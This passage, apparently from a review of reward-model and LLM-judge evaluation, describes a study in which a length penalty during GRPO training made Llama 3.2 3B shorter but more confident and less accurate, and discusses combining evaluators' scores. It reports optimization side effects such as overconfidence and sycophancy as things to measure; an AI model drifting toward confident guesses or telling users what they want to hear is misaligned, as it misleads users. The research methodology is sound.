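Once an investigation has traced a disagreement to a bias, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, the natural response is to correct it and retrain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can move the problem elsewhere. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, using four seeds at each of three penalty levels:

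| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

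Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. In a successful correction, true quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. In bias substitution, another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't improve. In overcorrection, quality falls without such a change, for instance because the penalty removes useful detail. (They have a separate category for corrections that improve quality but also shift another unwanted feature.)

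They prove that all of these outcomes can occur with the same benchmark figures, including accuracy and win rate. This is possible because training results depend on the starting model, while a typical reward-model benchmark uses a fixed set of stored answers. Suppose model X's short answers are mostly careful and correct, and model Y's are mostly confident guesses. A length penalty moves both toward short answers, which improves X and harms Y. The corrected reward model still gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because neither X nor Y wrote the stored answers.

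The formal proof keeps the rewards, the features, the benchmark and β fixed, and constructs four starting models that lead to four different outcomes. Even knowing the true quality of every stored answer wouldn't help tell these outcomes apart. The proof assumes a simplified setting in which rewards are linear, features are normally distributed, and training reaches the best policy under the KL-penalized objective. It shows that benchmark scores can completely fail to distinguish the outcomes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

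The theorem covers win rates on stored answers. It doesn't cover win rates that compare new answers from the tuned models, such as AlpacaEval's or those from the round robins used to rank preference-tuning methods. These comparisons can show whether the answers improved by the judge's standard, but not which other features of the answers changed.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask researchers to optimize policies with and without the correction, then measure how the new answers differ in true quality and in other features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Best-of-N or a short training run is enough to produce the answers. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models from different families and reporting how the correction changes the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving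 β.

They prove that this evidence is enough to tell the outcomes apart, but the result follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same measurements. The proof also assumes that true quality is known, but measuring it is usually the hardest part. A clean result covers only the features that somebody thought to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and still found a gap in the evidence. Five had lower true quality in at least one setting, including two that the team retested. Another 12 had reported improvements on new answers, but their evaluations didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution.

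Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt affect which method wins, so length bias should be checked within prompts rather than by the overall correlation between reward and length. One of the retested methods reduced the average overall correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four leading reward models then gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction.

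### One score or two

A combined score is practical because a team can deploy only one model. If the formula is fixed in advance, the score also prevents researchers from emphasizing whichever metric favors their method. Averaging two equally noisy evaluators gives 29 percent less random error than using either alone if their errors are independent, but only 17 percent less if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel.

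Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes don't help much. The best method Kohli tried recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

A combined score also hides disagreements worth investigating. In the 400-prompt example, the two win rates average 55 percent, just as they would if both evaluators had put A at 55 percent. Abahana recommends keeping even two judges' grades separate for this reason. *Judging the Judges* (2026) argues similarly that, in training, averaging two strongly conflicting ratings produces a reward that reflects neither judge's assessment. It instead gives such an answer the average reward of its group, so that the answer has no direct effect on the GRPO update.

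Choosing weights is also difficult. Azmat and colleagues wanted a single index for their framework but found no obvious way to put answer quality and safety on one scale. Even weighting them equally would be a judgment about how much safety matters relative to quality.

Publishing both evaluators' win rates and the cross-table is better than publishing only an average, because readers can't recover the separate results from an average but can calculate a combined score themselves. If a team needs one number for a decision, human labels are a better basis for it than arbitrary weights. The 57 percent estimate from the reviewed prompts combines both evaluators' verdicts in this way, using human labels to determine how much each combination counts.
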